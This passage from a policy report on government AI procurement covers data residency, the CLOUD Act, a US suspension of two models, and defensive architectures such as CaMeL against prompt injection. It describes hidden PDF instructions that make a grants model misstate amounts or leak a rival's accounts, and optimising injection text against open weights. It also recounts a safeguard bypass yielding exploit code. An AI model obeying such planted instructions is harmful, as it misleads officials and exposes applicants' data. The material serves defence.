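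The scans are unlikely to help much. They might catch a hijacked agent that starts breaking into databases, since Help Net Security reported that the monitoring can identify agents acting beyond their users' intentions. But they would probably miss one that writes $240,000 instead of $400,000 in a summary, because that looks like ordinary office work.

### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI faced the same problem but kept zero retention available for its frontier models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the text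 if it wants to appeal.

The two arrangements are now quite similar in who holds the text and who gets the alerts. The main difference is that Anthropic keeps text from its most capable models by default, unless an eligible customer arranges otherwise, while OpenAI still offers those customers zero retention, with some limits. OpenAI keeps any image flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, regardless of the customer's settings.

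Under its current terms, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model, with written notice. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead use an option that allows its staff to read flagged content. Anthropic can likewise change or withdraw its temporary zero-retention offer. A department that tells the public "our supplier keeps nothing" should therefore assign someone to check that this is still true.

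### What customer-held keys protect

A cloud provider normally encrypts stored files with keys that it manages. With customer-held keys, the provider encrypts each file with a separate data key, then encrypts that data key with a master key in the customer's key-management system. To open the file, the provider's software must request that the system decrypt the data key. The customer can log each request and can refuse it. If the customer withdraws permission, all stored copies under that key become unreadable, including any backups. This is useful when a supplier's terms don't mention backups.

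"Customer-held" keys may still have to be in a cloud provider's system. OpenAI works with key-management systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a customer that uses another system has to sync its keys to one of those three. A department that wanted its keys only on its own hardware therefore couldn't use the feature.

Encryption also stops protecting the charity's document when the model processes it. The stored copy is unreadable without the key, but ordinary inference needs the actual words, so the service decrypts the document first. The scanning software in both companies' safeguards needs readable text too, so a customer that holds the keys must still let that software use them.

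OpenAI is testing what it calls private inference, which Metz described as hiding prompts and answers from the company even during processing. Confidential computing, described earlier, is one way to attempt this. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, listed software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges such designs face. Even if private inference worked perfectly, the model would still process the charity's text.

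### When every byte stays onshore

Suppose the department gets every commitment it could ask for. It stores applications in Sydney and uses a regional endpoint there for inference. The cache, logs and backups stay in Australia. Any abuse-monitoring records go into the department's own storage, encrypted with its own keys, and only cleared staff in Canberra provide support.

The charity uploads its application from Wollongong, with the false "revised amount" still in the budget. The model again reports the request as $240,000 instead of $400,000, and a busy official reads the summary and recommends the grant. No copy of the application has left Australia, so the department has kept its residency promise even though the official relied on a false figure.

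Data theft can pass a data-residency audit. If a hidden instruction makes an Australian government office's AI system email a rival's accounts to an applicant whose mail server is in Melbourne, the accounts never leave the country.

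## Foreign law, provider control and nationally run models

A court in Virginia can order an American company to hand over files that it stores in a Sydney data centre, even though the court can't search the data centre itself. If the company's engineers can open those files from the United States, the company can comply without sending anyone to Australia. A residency commitment determines where a supplier stores the department's data, but the supplier must still obey the law of its own country.

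### What the CLOUD Act requires

The best-known law of this kind is the US Congress's *CLOUD Act* (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, 2018). The act requires a cloud or communications company that receives a valid order to preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. PolicyRisk's copy of the relevant section of the US Code, *Title 18, §2713*, had the same wording in April 2026.

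Possession and custody cover files on the company's own machines. Control is broader, and the Act doesn't define it. American courts usually ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the data, and some also accept a practical ability to get it. An Australian subsidiary may own the servers in Sydney, but if its American parent can tell it to copy a file, a court could well decide that the parent controls the file.

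An order could cover the grants office's stored applications, the model's summaries and any prompts the provider keeps. The provider can't hand over text it has already deleted, and files encrypted with keys that only the department holds would be unreadable.

The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* describes the CLOUD Act as a clarification that left the high standards for getting an order unchanged. But the Act also meant that storing data abroad no longer blocked a warrant. In 2016 a US appeals court had ruled that a warrant couldn't reach emails Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Congress wrote in the Act's findings that such limits were impeding investigations.

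### How a provider can object

A provider normally has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow an order for the contents of a customer's communications. To do so, it must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

The court can agree only if disclosure would break that law, the customer is foreign, and the interests of justice favour the provider. It weighs the investigators' interests against the foreign government's, and considers the penalties the provider might face and whether investigators could get the information in a less harmful way. Until the court rules, the provider has to preserve the data but usually doesn't have to hand them over.

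Only the provider can use this procedure, so the grants office would depend on an American company to argue its case. The provider would also need to show that disclosure would break an Australian law. A promise in its contract with the department probably wouldn't be enough.

A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. The UK's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The lawyers Bitkower and Orpett explain that, for other countries, the Act preserves the older and vaguer doctrine of comity, under which a judge may take foreign law into account out of respect for the other state.

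The agreements exist mainly so that police in the partner country can get evidence directly from American companies. Their orders must concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a court or another independent authority. The orders may not target Americans. The Act doesn't require the same protection for people in the partner country, although both agreements limit targeting in each direction. Those limits apply only to orders made under the agreements, and American prosecutors can still use an ordinary warrant. Australia's agreement therefore gives the department's supplier a better argument in court, but American authorities may still be able to obtain the files.

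The agreement may also help the government find out about such orders. A US court can forbid a provider from telling its customer about an order, but the provider may still inform a designated body in the partner government if the customer is a national or resident of that country. It isn't clear from the Act whether a government department counts as a national or resident.

### What the providers said under oath

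On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned two Microsoft France executives. Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. PPC Land reported that Carniaux said under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. According to ActuIA, the company's representatives said that Microsoft provides data if compelled to.

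The testimony accurately described the law, although many people took it as a damaging admission. Any American cloud company would have had to give the same answer. The testimony doesn't show how often American authorities ask for such data.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon testified under oath to a separate inquiry in May 2026. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, said the CLOUD Act doesn't permit bulk access. An order for content requires a judge and probable cause to believe the data contain evidence of a specific serious crime. She said Microsoft doesn't give out its customers' encryption keys and has never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority. She also noted that the European Union passed a similar law in 2023, which lets one member state's authorities order a cloud provider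 to produce evidence wherever it is stored.

Her statement is compatible with Carniaux's, since a company can have disclosed nothing so far and still be unable to promise that it never will. Amazon likewise said in 2025 that, since it began publishing the statistic in 2020, no request had led it to give the US government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States.

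These figures suggest that American prosecutors rarely seek foreign governments' files from cloud companies. But the figures come from the companies themselves, and American intelligence agencies have separate legal powers that the CLOUD Act doesn't cover. A grants office can probably treat the risk of disclosure as small, while a tax authority investigating American companies has more reason to worry.

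Google's public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told the same hearing that American ownership rules the company out of SecNumCloud, the French security qualification for sensitive data. Google therefore supplies its technology to S3NS, a company that the French defence group Thales controls. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or veto. Microsoft has a similar arrangement with Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up, and says it has no shares in Bleu or operational control over it.

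An American court would find it much harder to get files from S3NS or Bleu, French companies that Google and Microsoft don't control, but both companies still depend on American software. If the US government stopped Google or Microsoft from supplying updates, the French services would probably keep running for a while but become steadily less secure.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also lose access to a model while its data stay safe. In June 2026, every customer of Anthropic's two newest models lost access to them.

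Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cyber security. On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

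The letter cited national security authorities but didn't explain the specific concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved the suspension in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also cites a source who told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

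Anthropic complied but objected. It said the reported technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing it down.

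The directive named only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026) notes that cloud AI providers know their users' locations but not their citizenship, and that locations can be faked.

On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its other partners, including the foreign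 ones.

### Why local hosting didn't help

Hosting the models outside the United States made no difference. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The time stamp on the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) corresponds to late Saturday morning in Canberra, about four hours after the directive arrived.

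Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows that the suspension covered Amazon's Stockholm region as well as Northern Virginia. A Swedish agency that had chosen Stockholm to keep its processing in Europe would still have had all its data there, but could not have used Fable 5 to process it.

If the grants office had used Fable 5, its system could still have stored applications and extracted their text on Monday, but every call to the model would have returned an error. Staff could have gone back to reading the PDFs, or they could have switched to Opus 4.8, because the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models.

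Switching models would restore the service but could change how easily a charity can manipulate it. Given the range of results in the municipal study, an office that switched could make its system about eight times easier to attack without changing its own code. The office should therefore choose and test a replacement in advance. In Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Gartner analyst Mary Mesaglio made a related recommendation to design systems that don't depend on one model.

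Fable 5 also returned with different safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. A team using Fable 5 to maintain the grants software might therefore have had some requests sent to a weaker model. Anthropic had made this change to satisfy the US government, but it also applied to foreign customers.

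This single suspension matters mainly as a precedent, because the two models had been public for three days and few agencies could have come to depend on them. Computer Weekly described it as the first time the US government had used an export-control directive against an AI company, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it an escalation. Some experts doubted that export controls cover remote use of a model that stays in the United States. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected the government to change the regulations if a challenge on those grounds succeeded, so an agency shouldn't rely on the courts to keep its model running.

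### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency can have this kind of trouble with a domestic supplier. In February 2026, Amodei refused to let the US military use Anthropic's Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon banned Claude. Enciso noted in *AI giant Anthropic to set up Sydney office* that this label usually goes to Chinese and Russian firms suspected of helping foreign spies.

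Anthropic sued in March. By mid-June, a federal judge had ruled that the Pentagon couldn't enforce its directive, finding that the measures seemed designed to punish the company rather than address a genuine security concern. Computer Weekly also reported that the military had used Claude in the conflict with Iran despite the prohibition.

The Pentagon and Anthropic are both subject to American law, but they still couldn't agree on who decides how the military may use Anthropic's model. If the Australian government bought a model from an Australian company, it would avoid foreign courts, but the company could still set similar conditions on the model's use.

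### Australia's six contracting principles

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, or DTA, has since put both risks, foreign access to data and the loss of a service, into its guidance on large technology contracts. On 31 August 2026, the DTA published six principles for coordinated contracting arrangements, which are deals that cover the whole federal government. DTA's *Further Context* explains that coordinated procurements are mandatory for bodies such as the departments. Prospective sellers have to show that they can:

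- plan and deliver strategic capability at scale
- accept the government's requirements and protections
- contribute to broader economic benefits for Australians
- strengthen Australia's sovereignty
- preserve the government's choice of technology
- serve both small and large government buyers.

Under the sovereignty principle, the DTA will consider whether a seller or its parent company is subject to foreign laws that could override the protections in an Australian contract. Good practice includes keeping information in Australia and using Australian encryption that would prevent access even if a foreign authority ordered the parent company to provide it. Sellers should tell the government immediately if anyone accesses its information overseas. They should also provide continuity and redress if foreign action interrupts a service. The government, rather than the seller, decides which services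 are essential.

The DTA warns that a foreign order could remove access to a service or lead to the decryption of data stored in Australia. The agency will consider these risks, but they do not automatically exclude a seller, so the outcome depends largely on how strictly it assesses them.

Some of the good practices are also hard to follow with a hosted model. Australian encryption can protect the stored applications, but the model needs readable text during inference. A seller can promise compensation if the US government suspends a model, but it can't lawfully promise to ignore a US order. The most useful clause for the grants office would probably require the seller to keep a second model available, preferably from a supplier in another country. The principle on technology choice should make that clause easier to negotiate.

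The six principles also cover only part of what an agency needs to check. They don't address prompt injection, so a seller could satisfy all of them with a model that follows any instruction hidden in a PDF.

### Running the model on the state's own machines

An agency can avoid most of these problems by holding the model's weights itself. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways to do this. A government can train a model from scratch, as a Swiss public project did with Apertus. It can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and train it further on local material. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted models from Google and Meta in this way for Southeast Asian languages.

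Once the weights are on the department's machines, the developer can't switch the model off, change it or see the prompts. An American order to the developer wouldn't produce any applications, because the developer wouldn't have them. The department also chooses when to change versions, so its test results stay valid until then.

The advantage depends on where the department runs the model. If it runs an open-weight model on machines rented from an American cloud company, the CLOUD Act can apply to that company again. The fastest chips come mostly from American firms, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the US government already uses chip export controls as a tool of foreign policy. Such controls could prevent the department from buying more machines, though it could keep running the ones it already owned.

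Hyland-Wood and colleagues want Australia to have its own data, computing, models and AI policy, and suggest Apertus as an example to learn from. They also report that France referred explicitly to the suspension when it announced another €655 million for national AI capabilities. Lu and colleagues are more cautious and expect governments to use commercial models for routine work and keep closer control over critical uses. That seems the better plan for most countries.

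### Open weights and prompt injection

The charity's application would affect a nationally run model just as it would a hosted one, because both process the whole context in the same way. Owning the weights lets the department train the model to resist such attacks, but the department has to arrange that training. Downloaded weights usually come without the screening classifiers that suppliers often include with hosted models.

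An open-weight model can be much more vulnerable to prompt injection than the leading models. In September 2025, the US agency NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, with leading American models. It gave agents built on each model ordinary tasks in a simulated environment, along with malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents using the American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

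A department shouldn't ignore a difference that large, but the test doesn't show that publishing the weights caused it. The centre compared Chinese and American developers, who may have put very different amounts of work into training against injection. One of the American models in the wider evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. The models are also more than a year old, though the newer ones in the municipal study, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, still varied greatly in resistance.

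Publishing the weights does give attackers a more precise tool. An attacker who rents a hosted model can only send text, read the answer and try again. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how each token in the hidden paragraph affects the probability of the answer they want. If d is the application and x is the hidden paragraph, they look for the x that maximises

P("eligible" | s, u, d, x)

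where s and u are their guesses at the system prompt and the official's request. A program estimates which word changes would raise this probability the most, tests them, keeps the best one and repeats the process thousands of times. The result may look like gibberish, but white text in a PDF doesn't have to be readable to a person. The attacker does all of this on their own computer, so no supplier can notice the attempts.

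The department's testers can run the same search before attackers do and use the results to train the model or adjust its screening. Outside researchers can also test the model without anyone's permission. With a hosted model, the supplier decides how much testing customers may do.

The benefit of published weights to testers probably outweighs the help to attackers at a large agency with its own security team, but the weights mostly help attackers if a small grants office downloads a model and never tests it. The office could train the model further and keep the new weights secret, but attackers could still practise on the public original, and some of their attacks would work on the private version. Secret weights offer limited protection in any case, since attackers can practise on rented models.

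### What a national model costs

Lu and colleagues collected developers' reports on the computing that went into their models. DeepSeek's and Olmo's published costs both come to about $2 per chip-hour. The table applies that price to the other three models, whose developers gave only the hours.

| Model | What the developers did | Chip hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Trained from scratch | About 6 million | About $12 million (estimate) |
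| DeepSeek V3 | Trained from scratch | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Olmo 3.1 | Trained from scratch | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Llama-SEA-LION (70B) | Adapted an open-weight model | 76,000 | About $150,000 (estimate) |
| Gemma-SEA-LION (9B) | Adapted an open-weight model | 1,350 | About $2,700 (estimate) |

These figures look surprisingly affordable for a national government, but they omit large costs. Lu and colleagues warn that such reports often count only the final training run, leaving out earlier failed experiments and most of the cost of collecting data and hiring staff. Experienced engineers are scarce and expensive, and losing a single lead architect can delay a project by months or years. Training at this scale is also fragile. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model.

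The government would also have to keep paying for machines to run the model, people to secure it, and regular replacements for the model itself. Lu and colleagues note that commercial developers often replace their models within months to about a year. Officials who find the national model much worse than ChatGPT may go back to pasting files into personal accounts, which is what Sweden was trying to stop.

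Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than training one, and the grants office's tasks don't need a frontier model. The office could keep using a hosted model for daily work and have a smaller open-weight model ready on government machines. The team would need to keep testing the smaller model and use it for some real work every month, so that staff would know how to use it if the hosted one suddenly became unavailable.

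## System designs that limit the damage

The grants office should plan for the day its model does exactly what a hostile paragraph tells it to do. Better training and screening classifiers make that day less likely, but persistent attackers have beaten most of them. The expected harm is roughly

attempts × chance of success × harm from each success

and the designs in this section reduce the last term.

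In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this rule with current models, but an agent built for one job can, because its designers can remove the abilities it doesn't need. They describe six patterns for doing this, each of which makes the agent less useful in some way.

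### Permissions tied to the person and the task

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. Combining the Australian Manual's limit on tools with David C's stricter advice, which also takes account of who wrote the text, gives the grants office

permissions = officer's ∩ task's ∩ applicant's

While the model processes the charity's application, the system could let it open only records the charity may see, such as its own earlier applications. An injected instruction to fetch a rival's accounts would then fail.

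The drawback of this rule is that the office would have to build a separate tool for comparing files, which an officer would need if they suspected that one consultant had sent the same budget for ten charities. The rule also doesn't protect the summary, because the model can get the charity's own figures wrong without any special permission.

Permissions also tend to grow. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrated this with a fictional organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies recommend checking each request afresh and using credentials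 that expire when a job ends.

### Workflows that a document can't redirect

The action selector is the simplest of the six patterns. The model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A hostile document can't affect the model because it never processes documents. This pattern would suit a chatbot that directs applicants to the right form, but not an assistant that has to summarise a forty-page document.

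Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its steps before it retrieves anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. A file assistant whose plan is only to find and move files could also move sensitive ones to a public drive if a document can influence which files it looks for.

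A fixed plan also stops the model from adapting. An agent that queries a database without seeing the results can't tell whether they answer the question. The grants office loses little, since every application goes through the same steps and the office's programmers can write the plan themselves.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, the closest case to the grants office is a tool for screening résumés. If one model processes all the résumés together, a candidate can insert an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a particular company. The map-reduce pattern prevents this by giving each résumé to an isolated model, which returns fixed fields such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates. A candidate can still inflate their own score with an injected instruction, but can't lower anyone else's. However, somebody has to choose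 the fields in advance, and the ranking leaves out any strength that doesn't fit them.

### CaMeL, step by step

Some requests are too varied for a fixed workflow. For these, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, in which one model plans and uses tools while another processes untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which builds on that separation and also tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

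Suppose an officer asks the system to check whether application 4127 has audited accounts and to request them if not. The planning model receives that request and a description of the available tools, but no part of the application. It writes a short program, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
app = open_application(4127)
old = find_accounts(app.applicant_id)
attached = ask_reader("Are audited accounts attached?", app.files, yes_or_no)
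if old is empty and attached is no:
    send_email(app.contact, "Please send your audited accounts.")
```

The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the third line it calls the second model, the reader, with the charity's files. The files may contain a paragraph ordering the reader to email a rival's accounts, but the reader has no email tool and can return only "yes" or "no". The interpreter stores the answer under the name "attached" without showing it to the planning model. The hostile paragraph can therefore make the answer wrong, but it can't add a line to the program.

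The interpreter also labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. If the program combines x and y into a new value z, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels. For example, an email policy can require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. If a program mixed the fraud team's draft into a letter to the charity, the interpreter would block the letter because the charity isn't allowed to read the draft.

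### How much CaMeL blocks, and how much work it still does

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. Researchers add injections to the data the agent retrieves. Three groups re-ran CaMeL on it in 2026 while testing their own designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) and Nikolaou and colleagues used all four settings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used the bank setting, with CaMeL's policies switched on and then off.

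| Re-run of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | 18 of 48 with each of two models | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 32 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 completed runs |

The security results are excellent. CaMeL's completion rates are poor, but they depend on the setup and on the model that writes the plans. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, which used Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 tasks failed under both CaMeL and their own system because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A better planner would probably fix many of those. Both systems also blocked another 17 tasks as unsafe even though there was no attack, and a better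 planner may not help with these.

The last two rows show the effect of the separation alone. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the bank's 144 combinations of task and attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. The policies matter for the rest, where the plan already contains a payment or a message that an attacker could exploit. Switching the policies on stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

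### Later systems and the gaps they address

CaMeL protects a single agent, but an office may connect several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents, each running CaMeL without extra policies: a coordinator, one that searched a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent correctly handled the planted text as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

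Their fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the two channels. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without either defence, but the attacks were a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this result does not show immunity. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The two channels reduced it by about three more points on average. Adding policies would probably have reduced completion further.

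CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as "every application must reach an official". CaMeLoT maps every path the plan could take and checks each one against such rules before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns it to the planner, which tries again. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL wasn't built to enforce, so the result mainly illustrates the difference between the two designs. CaMeLoT can't check facts that emerge only at run time, such as who currently has access to a file, and leaves those to CaMeL.

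Tracking which values are trusted is also easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. They built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language whose tracking rules they proved correct with computer-checked proofs. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Part of the gain comes from letting the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it could have encountered an attack.

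Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file. The label correctly shows that the payment details came from the file, as the user intended, but tracking the source doesn't establish whether the office should trust that file. Garby and colleagues note that the same task also defeated CaMeL in its original evaluation.

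Some departments have old systems that an agent can operate only by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to this kind of work by having the planner write branches for everything the agent might meet, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, and hostile text on the screen couldn't add new actions. But a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger the branch written for real notices and get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The grants program above has the same weakness, since a false "yes" about the accounts means that nobody asks for them.

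### Checking outputs against authoritative fields

Labels that record a value's source become useful once the office has decided which source takes precedence. The defences in the municipal study had no such rule, but the grants office can write one for each important field. The amount requested and the finishing date come from the form, registration comes from the charity register, and the bank account comes from the finance system. Ordinary code, instead of the model, then checks these values against the programme's limits, such as whether a $400,000 request exceeds a $250,000 maximum.

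The summary needs similar treatment, because a false sentence next to a correct verdict would confuse the official. For the résumé tool, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a template with blanks. In the grants office, the template might state that the charity requests ___ over ___ months, and the code would fill both blanks from the form. The model would write only the project description, with page numbers, and the code would flag any dollar figure in it that conflicts with the form.

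Some flags will be false alarms. Honest applicants sometimes correct a figure in a covering letter, or give one amount with tax and another without, and an official has to review these cases. A check also can't help when the only evidence is prose. For example, no field holds the right answer when the office has to judge whether a project plan is realistic.

### Limiting what can leave

An outbound allow-list, which permits connections only to approved destinations, should be short and exclude services that forward requests, like the one EchoLeak used. The isolated reader needs no outgoing connections.

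If the office limits email to the four standard letters suggested earlier, the sending function needs only an application number and the choice of letter, but applicants would get stiffer, less helpful replies. The office could instead let the model draft free text for an official to edit. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked model could hide data in the draft using non-printing characters, so software would have to remove them.

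### When human approval fails

Approval works well as a control for rare, serious actions but poorly for routine ones. An official who reviews fifty emails a day reviews about 11,000 in a working year. If five of those are hostile, the official has to stay alert through roughly 2,200 harmless emails for each hostile one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

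The office can reduce the number of approvals by making routine actions safe. A standard letter that contains no case data arguably doesn't need approval, if the security assessor agrees. Officials could then give proper attention to the few messages with free text.

Approval also fails when the reviewer sees only the model's account of the proposed action. An official who relies on a summary falsified by an attacker can approve a grant based on false information, however carefully they read it. The screen should show the figure from the form next to any conflicting figure, with an image of each source page. The software's designers should decide which actions need approval, as the joint guidance recommends, because a hijacked model could classify its own action as routine.

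### Logs and recovery

The office can find out which decisions an attack affected only if it has kept the original file, the extracted text, everything the model received and wrote, and the model's version. The model shouldn't be able to change these records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents away from the logs, and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

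They also recommend a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. This repairs the software but doesn't correct the decisions it has already influenced. If the office finds a hostile paragraph in one application, it should search its stored inputs for the same paragraph and have someone decide every matching application again from the original documents. A delay of, say, ten working days between approval and payment would give it time to do this.

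Full logs create a new collection of sensitive text that somebody could steal. They also contain the attacks, so the office should keep them out of the record search.

### What the five countries' guidance asks for

The May 2026 guidance on agentic AI from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand includes a version of nearly every design above, but is much less specific about how to build them.

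| Design | What the agencies recommend | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Minimum access for each task, checked at every request | Whether access should shrink to the rights of a document's author |
| Fixed workflow | Explicit control flows that keep agents within authorised actions | Who writes the plan, and whether before or after the agent retrieves documents |
| Separate models | Distinct roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" | Whether the planner may see untrusted text |
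| Provenance | References showing where key parts of an answer came from | Which source wins when two conflict |
| Output checks | Confirmation of critical points against multiple sources | Which sources count as independent |
| Human approval | Approval before high-impact actions | What the reviewer must see, and how many approvals one person can handle |
| Recovery | Tested incident plans, rollback and reversible actions | How long to keep the model's inputs, and how to reopen past decisions |

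Some of this vagueness is reasonable in advice for everyone from power companies to defence departments. The Australian Manual's later controls and guidelines also supply some of the missing detail, such as what an approver should see. But the vagueness about independent sources could mislead a grants office, which might count a budget, a project plan and a covering letter as three independent sources even though the same charity wrote them all. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents check each other's outputs. This would catch random mistakes but could easily miss a false figure that both agents had taken from the same budget.

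Their advice to use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" is a larger difficulty. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but don't say where low risk ends. Searching PROTECTED files is hard to describe as non-sensitive, so a strict reading would rule out the grants office's record search and email function. The office could comply by using ordinary code for those jobs and giving the model text to read but no tools, which is also the better design.

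### The grants office, redesigned

The new system has no planning model. Applicants enter the amount, dates, income and registration number in a web form, and ordinary code checks them against the programme's conditions. An isolated reader processes each application's attachments in a separate call. It returns a description of the project with page numbers, and any values it finds for the same fields. The code fills in the summary template, flags conflicts and sends every application to an official, including those that fail a condition.

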